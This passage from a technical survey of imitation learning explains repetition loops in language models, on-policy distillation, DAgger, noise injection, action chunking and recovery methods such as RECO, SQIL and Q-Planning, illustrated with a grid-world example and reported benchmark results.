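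Two leading closed models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also looped on about 5 to 7 per cent of LoopBench, though never on AIME 2025. Repeated digits, unlike repeated sentences, remained a problem even at temperature 1. In loops of sentences, the meaning began to repeat before the exact words did. Once the words repeated, the model gave each next token a probability close to 1. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes repetition as a self-reinforcing condition that is hard to leave.

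Gaps in the demonstrations only partly explain text loops. Errors at familiar decision points can also start them, and the repeated text then makes each further repetition more likely. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a full-sized model.

### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, the student clones text that the teacher wrote. *On-policy distillation* instead trains the student on its own text, in four steps:

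1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token at that point.
3. The score for a token is ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's.
4. Training raises the student's probability for tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative ones. The student then writes new responses.

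If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is about −1.8. If the student gives a token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the score is about 1.3. The average total score over a response is the negative of the *reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's.

The method resembles DAgger because the student is taught in states it has reached. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says the method has become a standard part of training for open-weight models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K3. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) points out two practical drawbacks. The teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens, and a large teacher has to process the student's text during training.

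### Learning from a noisy expert

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy methods have room to improve on cloning when the expert makes random errors and the goal is to match what it would achieve without them. In the paper's model, the expert takes its proper action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution. Outside this setting, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning, which has no explicit dependence on the horizon, seems to leave little room for on-policy methods to do better.

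Suppose the expert takes a noisy action at 5 per cent of steps (η = 0.05), and every noisy action leads to a dead end. A demonstration then gets through 100 steps about once in 170 runs, and through 200 steps about once in 28,500. Only these rare runs show what to do near the end. A student that has learned the earlier steps and always takes its most probable action reaches the later ones in every rollout. The noisy expert's advice there is right 95 per cent of the time, so a few queries are enough to identify the correct action.

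Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline method needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon H, like (1 − η)^(−H), even if it knows the noise rate η and the noise distribution. With the same knowledge, their on-policy method needs a number of rollouts that grows only as H². The exponential factor matters only when η is well above 1/H; with 100 steps and 1 per cent noise, it is less than 3.

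If the learner doesn't know the noise, the guarantee requires more assumptions. The proper expert must be deterministic, and its action must remain the most likely one despite the noise. If the noise rate is at most α and the noise gives no single action a probability above ρ, the second assumption holds when α(1 + ρ) < 1. The number of rollouts needed then depends on the number of candidate policies but not explicitly on the horizon.

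Both on-policy guarantees assume that the candidates include the proper expert and that the noise rate on the expert's usual path is the same as in the student's strangest states. A human adviser or a teacher model may be much less reliable in those states.

The experiments support a version of on-policy distillation in which the student always writes its most probable token during training. In one task, a small model had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. The expert had a 20 per cent chance of making its first error at each token, and everything it wrote after that error was noise. Only this version of distillation learned the task. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation, which samples the student's tokens, learned nothing from over a million interactions with the expert.

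A second test used school mathematics problems and set the teacher's temperature so high that it got every answer wrong. One form of the new method still learned something useful, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation stayed at zero. With the teacher at its normal temperature, all the on-policy methods did substantially better than cloning. Neither test matches the theorem's noise model exactly.

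Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, reach a more favourable conclusion about offline data. If the goal is to match the teacher, errors included, a suitable offline method can do as well as the best on-policy one, up to constant factors, provided the teacher reveals all its probabilities at each step. They also construct a case where common on-policy methods keep a bad student because they evaluate a better student in states that the better student would rarely reach. Their conclusion about offline data is compatible with the less favourable one, which treats copying the teacher's errors as failure rather than success.

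### When the teacher continues the student's loop

On-policy distillation can make loops more common because the teacher model processes the student's text as if the teacher had generated it. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found that responses could suddenly become much longer and more repetitive during training, before performance dropped sharply. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the share of repetitive responses rose from 16.8 to 48.4 per cent. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

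Training doesn't correct this because the teacher also predicts the repetition. After several repetitions, both models may give the next repeated token a probability of 0.999. The token's score, which is the log of the ratio between those probabilities, is then ln 1 = 0, so training doesn't discourage the student from repeating it. Yu and colleagues found that 16 repetitions reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. Given the start of a student's loop, the teacher continued it in 93 per cent of cases. In the grid, this would be like an expert at (5,2) telling the agent to keep moving right because it has done so for the last hundred steps.

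One remedy trains the student model only on the tokens where it and the teacher disagree most. It limits the penalty for any one token and teaches the student tokens that it almost never writes but the teacher favours. For one small student, average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 6.9 per cent with standard on-policy distillation to 20.2 per cent with this method, and the average response shrank from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens.

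Training on shorter student texts can also help. *Less is More* (2026) reports that a teacher's accuracy fell to about the untrained student's level when the teacher had to continue a response after some 300 tokens of the student's writing. Training on only the first 50 to 200 tokens of each response worked better than training on whole responses.

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some overlong responses to a teacher and student that use different end tokens, rather than to the teacher giving a loop high probability. The teacher gives the student's usual end token a low probability, so training makes the student progressively less likely to stop.

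*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that it is often better to collect responses from the student once, before training, and have the teacher score that fixed set. The fixed responses can't grow longer during training, whereas the responses the student generated during standard on-policy distillation eventually became longer than the teacher's. The fixed set still contains the untrained student's mistakes, which text written by the teacher would not contain.

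## Closing the gaps with recovery examples, noise and action chunks

If an expert never strays from the intended path, the demonstrations don't show how to return to it. Before deploying a policy, we can compute the missing recovery examples, ask the expert what to do in states the policy has reached, or record the expert recovering from deliberate disturbances. A policy can also commit to several actions at a time, which adds no examples but lets it make decisions less often.

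### ALVINN's shifted images

The people who trained ALVINN drove down the middle of the road, so their recordings contained no examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, created such examples from the existing images. For each camera image, a program produced 14 more in which the van appeared shifted by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated by up to 6 degrees. The camera's position relative to the ground was known, so the program could use perspective geometry to calculate how the image should change.

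The program also had to change the steering direction. It took the point the driver was steering towards, a fixed distance ahead, and calculated how to steer the displaced van to that point. Suppose the point is 10 metres ahead and the driver is going straight. If the altered image places the van half a metre too far right, the point lies about 3 degrees to the left, so the network learns to steer left. If the van in the image also points 3 degrees left, the correct action is to go almost straight.

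Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 0.25 metres. Both versions trained on a changing set of 200 images, which kept images of a long straight stretch from displacing those of bends. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

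This method needs no extra work from the expert and no practice, but the programmer must be able to compute both what the camera would see and what the right action would be. Both follow from geometry on a road, but neither does when a robot has knocked over a cup. The equivalent in our grid would be writing "down" into the 20 empty cells by hand.

Computed examples also cover only the changes the programmer thought of. One ALVINN network had learned to rely on a ditch to the right of a dirt road. When the van drove the other way, it swerved from side to side. Shifting the images by a metre could not have prepared the network for a ditch on the left.

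### DAgger step by step

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets the missing actions from the expert. On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models. The method of Ross and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
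4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the basic grid, a round of DAgger would add nothing new, because a clone that copies the expert exactly never leaves row 1. So suppose the floor is slippery, the fallback action is "right", and the agent slips up from (3,1). In a run of ten steps, it chooses actions in these cells:

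(1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2), (4,2), (5,2), (5,2), (5,2), (5,2), (5,2)

If the expert steps down whenever it is above row 1, it labels the first three states "right" and the other seven "down". After retraining, an agent that slips into (3,2) or (4,2) steps straight back to row 1, and an agent in (5,2) steps down into the goal.

If the agent slips upward from (1,1) in the next round, it lands on (1,2) and moves right through (2,2) to (3,2), where it now turns down. Once (1,2) and (2,2) are labeled, every cell in row 2 has a label. Rows 3 to 5 still have no data, but the agent now has to slip upward again from row 2 to get there.

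Five of the ten labels in the first round were for the same cell. A looping policy spends most of its run inside the loop, so DAgger is good at finding loops, but the expert then labels the same states many times. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose some actions during data collection, with a probability β that shrinks from round to round. With β = 0.5, the agent would leave (5,2) after two steps on average.

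### The guarantee and its condition

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in its own H-step rollouts, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Ross and colleagues prove that the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uHε.

In the grid, each step before the goal counts as a loss of 1. The worst action takes the agent one cell further from the goal instead of one cell nearer, so u is 2. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the policy loses at most 2 steps on average. If row 2 were lava, a single step up could lose the agent the rest of the run. Then u could be as large as H, and the bound would be H²ε, the same as for cloning. The guarantee improves on cloning only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. Asking the expert doesn't help in the worst-case environments of Rajaraman and colleagues,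 where the expert can't recover.

The proof that DAgger finds a policy with a small ε treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a policy and then learns its error on the states that this policy reached. Retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* strategy, so its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies must be as good as the average. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH.

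The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape as a function of its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to most current policies. DAgger also can't push ε below the error of the best available policy on the collected data, and that error may remain large if the robot can't perceive something the expert relies on.

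### The racing and Mario experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. A human labelled each image with a steering command, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. More laps driven by the human didn't reduce the clone's falls, because most of those laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15. The policy steered five times a second, so labelling 15 laps at game speed would take about 50 minutes.

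In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned Mario scored low partly because he got stuck against obstacles, although Ross and colleagues don't report how often this happened. DAgger collected data in those positions, the planning program labelled them, and later policies learned to get free. Mario travelled 2,980 units on average with the simplest version, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. He travelled 3,030 when the planner also chose some of the actions, with a probability that halved each round. The difference is small, but Ross and colleagues suggest that the simplest version may have collected too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

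DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent in handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as an input. That guess is a small part of the input, so a wrong one does much less damage than a wrong turn in a race.

### When a person takes over

In DAgger, the expert provides action labels while the policy is in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that an unfinished policy may do something dangerous on a real vehicle, and that people give worse labels when the vehicle doesn't respond to their steering as they expect. In their human-gated version, a person watches the policy, takes over when necessary and drives back to safety, and these corrections become training data. The method also learns a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the finished policy will perform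 badly. HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and cloning in simulated and real driving tests.

When a cautious supervisor takes over early, the data include less about the later stages of a failure. For example, a person who takes over in (3,2) records "down" there and prevents the agent from reaching (5,2). The agent will no longer get to (5,2) by that route, but if it starts there, it will still bump into the wall forever.

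In *InfraVLA*, Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) used takeovers to train a robot in a simulated warehouse. The robot had to reach a goal while forklifts blocked some aisles, and ceiling cameras showed which ones. After training on demonstrations, it succeeded in 77.8 per cent of 72 test scenarios. It often crossed to the opposite aisle although the aisle ahead was free. Every crossing in the demonstrations began with the same slight turn, and the policy had learned to continue any such turn instead of using the ceiling cameras.

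To collect corrections, the researchers ran this policy from positions near the points where routes divide. If it strayed more than half a metre from the demonstrated path, a route-planning program acting as supervisor took over at a random step between where the policy left the path and where it crossed that limit. The researchers kept only the supervisor's drive back.

Six of these corrections raised success to 100 per cent, and the share of runs that took the shortest route rose from 44.4 to 91.7 per cent. The same amount of extra training without corrections left success at 75.0 per cent. Vierling and colleagues explain that the corrections include slight turns that don't lead to a crossing, so the robot's heading no longer predicts its route.

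Each of these results comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same simulated building. The researchers didn't collect such corrections on their physical robot because it made too few suitable errors in a small test area. They did try recoveries from starting positions they chose themselves, but these made performance worse. Recovery examples may therefore need to come from states the policy actually reaches.

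### Disturbing the expert

In *noise injection*, a program adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, and the expert corrects their effects. The demonstrations then include departures from the path and the expert's recoveries, without anyone running an unfinished policy.

Suppose one in ten of the expert's moves in the grid goes in a random wrong direction. About 140 of 1,000 demonstrations will then enter row 2, but only about five will reach row 3. Noise provides many examples close to the path but very few further away.

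The disturbances should be about as large as the clone's own errors. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) trains a clone, measures its error and uses that to set the noise for the next demonstrations. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) describes this as minimising an upper bound on the mismatch between the clone's runs and the disturbed expert's. For normally distributed noise, the best variance equals the clone's mean squared error. If the clone's steering is typically off by 2 degrees, the noise should have a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

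On a simulated humanoid, DART's disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80 per cent less than the expert. When people taught a physical robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62 per cent better than cloning on average.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that the noise doesn't have to adapt to the policy. One round of data collection with a fixed noise level can be enough. The two one-dimensional systems from the discussion of continuous actions illustrate why. Undisturbed demonstrations can't tell them apart. Now start from a deviation x of 0 and add 0.1 to one action:

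- In system A, x becomes 0.1, and the expert responds with −0.06.
- In system B, x becomes −0.1, and the expert again responds with −0.06.

A straight line through the origin and the recorded point has a slope of −0.6 in system A and 0.6 in system B, which are the two experts' rules. One disturbance is enough to distinguish the two systems, which undisturbed demonstrations cannot do, however many are collected. Noise also helps in larger systems. It enters the system through the actions, as a clone's errors do, so it most clearly reveals the deviations that would grow fastest.

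The recordings must contain the action the expert intended, not the disturbed action the robot carried out. Training on the disturbed actions failed badly on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise. Disturbances in opposite directions don't cancel exactly in a nonlinear system, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs can be slightly wrong on the undisturbed path.

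Zhang and colleagues prove that when half the data is of each kind, the clone's total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most proportional to H times its error on the training distribution. This bound rules out exponential growth, provided the system and the policies are smooth and deviations fade under the expert's control. The proof may not cover tasks in which a robot makes and breaks contact with objects. On HalfCheetah, this simple method did about as well as DAgger and DART.

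### Why action chunks might reduce departures

A policy that uses *action chunks* outputs a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it responds to a new image. Current robots may act this way for up to a second. One common explanation for the benefit is that the policy makes fewer decisions. With chunks of ten, a 100-step run has ten decisions instead of 100. If each decision had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, with or without chunks, the chance of at least one mistake would fall from 63 to 10 per cent. This comparison is probably too favourable, because any of the ten actions in a chunk may be wrong.

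Zhang and colleagues give a different reason, which the same two systems can illustrate. In system B, the next deviation is 0.5x − u. A clone that uses system A's rule, u = −0.6x, therefore multiplies the deviation by 1.1 at each step.

Suppose the clone plans two actions at once, still using system A's rules. Its first action is again −0.6x. In system A, that would leave a deviation of −0.1x, so the second planned action is 0.06x. In system B, the deviation is 1.1x after the first action, and after the second it is 0.5 × 1.1x − 0.06x = 0.49x. The deviation now roughly halves every two steps, although the clone's rule is as wrong as before.

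For systems that settle on their own, Zhang and colleagues prove that moderately long chunks keep the clone's total deviation within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the run. The policy has to carry out the chunk, because predicting a long sequence and using only its first action doesn't give the same protection.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition, because a low-level controller moves the arm to each commanded position. HalfCheetah doesn't, and action chunks performed very badly there. If an uncorrected deviation grows by 20 per cent at each step, it grows about sixfold over ten steps in which the policy uses no new images.

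Chunks don't fill gaps in the data. An agent in (5,2) that plans "right" four times will bump into the wall four times and then make the same plan again. If the agent slips out of row 1 in the middle of a chunk, it can't respond until the chunk ends.

### Testing the explanation

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026), Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether action chunks help mainly by limiting the build-up of errors. They found that a difference in memory usually mattered more. Many robot policies receive only the latest one or two images, while human experts also act on what they remember.

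Suppose an expert pauses for ten steps and then moves on. Of the 11 recorded actions in that position, ten are "wait" and one is "move". A policy that sees only the current image and takes the most probable action waits forever. If it instead samples actions at their recorded frequencies, it waits ten steps on average, and in about 15 per cent of runs it is still waiting after 20 steps. A policy that copies recorded sequences of 11 actions can't get stuck, because every such sequence that starts during the pause includes the move.

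Zeng and colleagues trained policies that received two images and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of the 15 the robot carried out before the next prediction. In four simulated tasks with human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as this number increased. When the demonstrations came from experts without memory, such as scripted programs, the policies did best with one action at a time. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to one of the scripts, carrying out several actions at a time worked better again.

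They also tried to reduce the build-up of errors directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, the policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time. With 200 or more, this advantage disappeared. Three rounds of human-gated corrections changed the best number of actions slightly for the memoryless expert and not noticeably for the expert with memory. The build-up of errors therefore matters, especially when data are scarce, but the expert's memory had a larger effect in this task.

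The corrections fixed missed insertions but not loops in which the robot repeatedly aligned a table leg without inserting it. The correcting expert used the same hidden memory as before, so its corrections were just as ambiguous to a policy given two images. They also took a lot of labor, because one person had to mark where the policy first went wrong in 1,500 failed runs across all the settings.

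Noise injection improved some results but didn't clearly give shorter execution an advantage. It is also a poor fit for action chunks. Each recorded action responds to a state the noise has already changed, so the recorded sequence may not work as a plan for an undisturbed run.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, from the same month, tested whether a policy has to commit to its actions at all. A *delayed policy* chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. In another version, the delay changes at random from step to step. The table shows success rates on two simulated benchmarks.

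| Policy | 90 LIBERO tasks | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current image | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

An older image comes from a time when fewer errors had built up, so it tends to be closer to the training data. It can also help with pauses, since it may show what happened before the pause began. On LIBERO, these benefits were enough for a policy to match action chunks without committing to several actions in advance. On Tool Hang, the random delay came much closer to matching chunks. The researchers' explanation is that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many earlier images, and that using all of these predictions works like combining several models.

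The two studies agree that human memory partly explains why chunks help, but disagree about how much. The delay study found little correlation between how strongly a task's demonstrations depended on memory and how much chunks helped. It used 50 demonstrations per LIBERO task, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more, so errors may have mattered more in the delay study's data.

If the expert's memory is the problem, giving the policy more images is a more direct solution. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 per cent success, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy with two images. On a physical robot tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a policy that saw eight images and carried out few actions at a time succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The best two-image policy succeeded in 15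 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More images also bring back the risk that the policy copies its own past actions. Performance fell substantially as Zeng and colleagues added images in one simulated version of a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. On the physical robot, the policy did worse with 12 images than with eight.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on who can act as the expert, how dangerous practice is and how many labels the project can afford.

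| Situation | Method to try first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry or a known model gives the right correction | Computed examples | Covers only the changes the programmer thought of |
| The expert is a program and practice is safe, as in simulation | DAgger | Runs bad policies and collects many repeated labels |
| The expert is a person and can stop the robot in time | Takeovers | Someone has to watch the runs |
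| The expert can record more runs, but the policy can't practise | Noise injection | Covers only states near the path |
| The expert is no longer available | Chunks of different lengths | Slower reactions, and harmful if the system is unstable |
| A single mistake ends the run | More demonstrations, from varied starting states | Rare states may still be missing |

If the policy already predicts several actions, changing how many it carries out requires no new labels or training. Zeng and colleagues found that the best setting could raise success rates by tens of percentage points, so this is a sensible first test. A policy that predicts only one action must first be retrained to predict several, but it can use the same demonstrations.

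When labels are hard to get, it makes sense to use them on the first few states after the policy leaves the path. In the DAgger example, the last four labels for (5,2) added nothing, while a single label at (3,2) would have prevented the loop in that run. A person can review recordings of failed runs and label each new kind of departure once. This works if the right action is clear from the recording, but for movements that depend on touch or timing, the person may need to control the robot.

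A team could also combine these methods by recording the first demonstrations with noise, so that the policy learns to correct small deviations, and then using takeovers for the larger failures that remain. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction with the expert adds once the data include noise.

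## Returning to known states without new demonstrations

Once the expert is unavailable, nobody can label new states or record more corrections. The old demonstrations remain, often along with other resources such as a model of how actions change the state, a place to practise or a record of which runs succeeded. Some methods use these to train an agent to return to states it knows. Others leave the policy unchanged and intervene during a run when the robot appears to be in trouble.

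### Matching the expert's frequencies

MIMIC-MD, the method with which Rajaraman and colleagues reduced the H² factor in the loss, needs a model that gives the probability of every next state after every action. It has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action in every state that the first half visits, separately for each time step.
3. In the second half, find the runs that at some point leave the states of the first half. Count how often the expert is in each state, and takes each action there, at each step from then on.
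4. Among the policies that satisfy step 2, choose the one whose own frequencies, computed from the model, come closest to these counts.

Suppose only (2,1) and (3,1) in our grid are slippery, and an agent leaving either cell slides up 1 per cent of the time. Each half contains 100 demonstrations. The expert never slips in the first half. In the second, it slips twice from (2,1) to (2,2), and both times it steps down and carries on, reaching (3,1) at step 5. No demonstration contains (3,2), so ordinary cloning has no action to copy there.

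In the model, a slip from (3,1) puts the agent in (3,2) at step 4. If the agent then goes down, it is back in (3,1) at step 5. Together with the slips from (2,1), this puts about 2 per cent of runs in (3,1) at that step, which matches the counts. If it goes up instead, only 1 per cent of runs are in (3,1) at step 5, and another 1 per cent are in (3,3), which the expert never visited. "Down" therefore fits the counts better, although nobody demonstrated it in (3,2).

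For a deterministic expert, the expected loss is at most on the order of the smaller of |S|H³ᐟ²/N and H√(|S|/N). With 100 states, a horizon of 50 and 10,000 demonstrations, these bounds are 3.5 and 5 out of a possible 50, ignoring constants, compared with 25 for cloning. Even with a perfect model, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of |S|H/N, which is 0.5 here. If the expert chooses actions stochastically, Rajaraman and colleagues have no better guarantee than the one for MIMIC-EMP.

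Step 4 is hard to compute because the frequencies at time step 50 depend on products of up to 50 action probabilities. However, an approximate solution is enough, and it adds only its own error to the bound. The model can also be approximate.

MIMIC-MD doesn't help in a state that the agent has no chance of reaching under the model. If someone puts the agent in (3,5), its action there doesn't affect any of the frequencies in step 4, so the action is as arbitrary as any clone's, and the agent may keep bumping into a wall until the horizon.

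### Reusing moves from other tasks

RECO, the method that Ponnambalam and colleagues tested on the taxi driver, builds a partial model from the existing demonstrations. A state in the taxi problem consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. If the taxi is somewhere the expert drove only while serving a different passenger, the full state is unvisited, but a move north has the same effect as it did in the demonstrations.

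RECO therefore ignores the passenger and the destination and collects every recorded move between positions. It simulates a problem in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a fully recorded state and 0 otherwise, and any unrecorded move leads to a dead end. Value iteration then finds the shortest route back that uses only recorded moves. Once the taxi reaches a fully recorded state, the clone takes over again. If the value of the current state is zero, no such route exists and the agent asks a person for help.

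On a 5×5 grid with 500 states, an agent trained by plain behavioural cloning still needed help in about 60 per cent of test runs after 150 demonstrations. The best version of RECO needed almost no help after about 80 and earned nearly as much reward as the expert. Copying the action from the nearest recorded position did very badly, perhaps because nearby positions can have a wall between them.

Because the values rise along the route, the agent can't loop in a deterministic world as long as the simplified model is correct. The designer has to make sure the model is correct. If RECO also ignored the taxi's row, it would treat a move east that worked in one row as possible in every row, and a taxi beside a wall could push against it forever.

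In our grid, RECO would request help in (3,2), because every recorded move goes right and none leads down. It would succeed if the recordings also included trips down column 3 to another goal. The method is unnecessary when the demonstrations cover the space well. In a continuous navigation task, RECO beat the clone when the expert's starting positions left part of the space unexplored. When the expert started from anywhere, the clone came close to the expert after about 1,000 demonstrations, and RECO had no noticeable advantage.

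### Rewarding demonstrated actions

An agent that can practise can learn to return to states its demonstrations cover, even if nobody has defined a reward for the task. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) describes two ways to create a reward from demonstrations. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's recorded moves and 0 for each of the agent's own. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes its reward from a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's.

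A simplified version of SQIL shows the effect on the grid. The four demonstrated moves earn 1, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the agent goes on earning 1 per step once it has reached the goal, which makes the goal worth 10. Each cell in row 1 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 as well. After enough practice, the agent has these values in (3,2):

| Action in (3,2) | Next cell | Value of the action |
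|---|---|---|
| Down | (3,1), worth 10 | 9 |
| Left or right | (2,2) or (4,2), worth 9 | 8.1 |
| Up | (3,3), worth 8.1 | 7.3 |

The agent goes down and follows row 1 to the goal. No demonstration contains (3,2), but the cell now has a value because it is one move from demonstrated cells. Each row's value is 10 per cent lower than that of the row below it, so "down" is the best action in all 20 unvisited cells.

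The assumption about the goal is essential. If the rewards stop at the goal, moving right from (4,1) earns only 1. Repeatedly stepping left to (3,1) and back earns 1 on every second move, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. The agent would then return from (3,2) to row 1 and move between (3,1) and (4,1) forever. The reward causes this loop, so more practice would only reinforce it.

In SQIL itself, the agent's own moves earn 0 even when they match the expert's. If half the training examples of "right" in (3,1) come from the agent, the move earns 0.5 on average, still more than an undemonstrated move.

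GAIL's reward changes during training. If a state-action pair makes up a share e of the expert's steps and a share l of the agent's, the best possible classifier gives it a probability of D = e/(e + l) of coming from the expert. A common choice of reward is −ln(1 − D). Suppose the agent is stuck between (3,1) and (4,1). "Right" in (3,1) makes up a quarter of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/3 and the reward is 0.41. "Right" in (4,1) now occurs only in the demonstrations, so D approaches 1 and the reward grows without limit. This reward therefore pushes the agent out of the loop. A bump at (5,2) has a D of 0, so its reward is 0.

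Wu and Choudhury tested a related method that learns a reward function by raising the reward for the expert's moves and lowering it for the agent's. In their example, the expert always descends the left edge of a seven-level tree. The agent has "shaky hands", meaning that a random action replaces its chosen one 20 per cent of the time. It can also climb back to the previous node. The clone had no data away from the left edge and couldn't recover. The agent that practised learned to return to the expert's path and earned more reward.

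All these methods need a safe place for the agent to practise, because it learns the value of (3,2) only by going there. If a mistake is irreversible, the agent can at best learn during practice to avoid it.

### Adding values to a frozen clone

Practising with a very large robot policy is expensive, and further training can damage what the policy already does well. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, therefore leave the clone unchanged and train a smaller value network beside it. Their method, Q-Planning, works as follows:

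1. Train the value network on the original demonstrations, with a reward of 1 when the task succeeds and 0 at every other step.
2. During a run, sample 32 or 64 short action sequences from the clone and estimate the value of each.
3. Carry out a weighted average of the samples, with more weight on those with higher values.
4. After a batch of runs, add the successes and the failures to the data and update the value network.

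Step 4 can use failures, as offline reinforcement learning does, because a failed run is simply one that earned 0.

Suppose our grid clone gives "right" a probability of 0.97 in (5,2) and each other action 0.01. A set of 64 samples then contains at least one "down" 47 per cent of the time. Grid moves can't be averaged, so the program would take the sample with the highest value. If the values are correct, the agent steps down into the goal after about two steps on average, instead of about 100 with one sample per step. But if the clone never produces "down", taking more samples won't help. Giridhar and colleagues call this the main limit of their method.

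The table shows success rates on two simulated benchmarks and two tasks with a physical two-armed robot.

| Task | Clone alone | Values from demonstrations | Values after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| RoboTwin (two-armed tasks) | 83.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| Stacking cups, physical robot | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Putting a card in a wallet, physical robot | 25% | 40% | 80% |

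On LIBERO-10, the gain before practice was only six successes in 200 runs, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in simulation came from practice. The physical robot practised for five rounds of 20 runs per task, and a person recorded whether each run succeeded. After retraining on its successful runs alone, the clone succeeded only 55 per cent of the time with the cups and 30 per cent with the wallet, which suggests that the failures contained much of the useful information.

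The averaging in step 3 looks risky. The values lie between 0 and 1, and a sample with value Q gets a weight proportional to e^Q, so the best sample can have at most about 2.7 times the weight of the worst. If two samples pass an obstacle on opposite sides and have values of 0.6 and 0.3, their weights are 0.57 and 0.43, and the average heads almost straight for the obstacle. But such conflicts were probably rare on LIBERO-10, where averaging did better than always taking the highest-valued sample, which levelled off at 95 per cent.

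The value network doesn't change during a run, so a robot can still repeat an action whose estimated value is too high. A run that ends this way counts as a failure, and the next update lowers the estimates that caused it.

### Retracing the arm's path

The remaining methods must detect and respond to trouble while a fixed policy is running. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* uses a small network to estimate the probability that a run will fail from the policy's internal signals. The network is trained on about 8,000 to 20,000 earlier runs of the same policy, each labelled only as a success or a failure. When the estimate passes a threshold, a controller pauses the policy, reverses the arm's recent movements and lets the policy try again.

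On LIBERO's long tasks, with 2,500 runs per policy, Backtrack had these results:

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% |

Both columns use the doubled time limits. The extra time alone added only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so most of the original failures were not just slow runs.

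Retreating can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. If retreats rescue a fraction c of the runs that would fail and spoil a fraction b of those that would succeed, the success rate changes by cF − bS, where F and S are the shares of runs that would fail and succeed without retreats. On one group of shorter tasks, π0.5 failed in only 0.8 per cent of runs, so spoiling 1 per cent of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. On the long tasks, a lower threshold combined with longer retreats reduced π0.5's success rate from 94.7 to 92.8 per cent.

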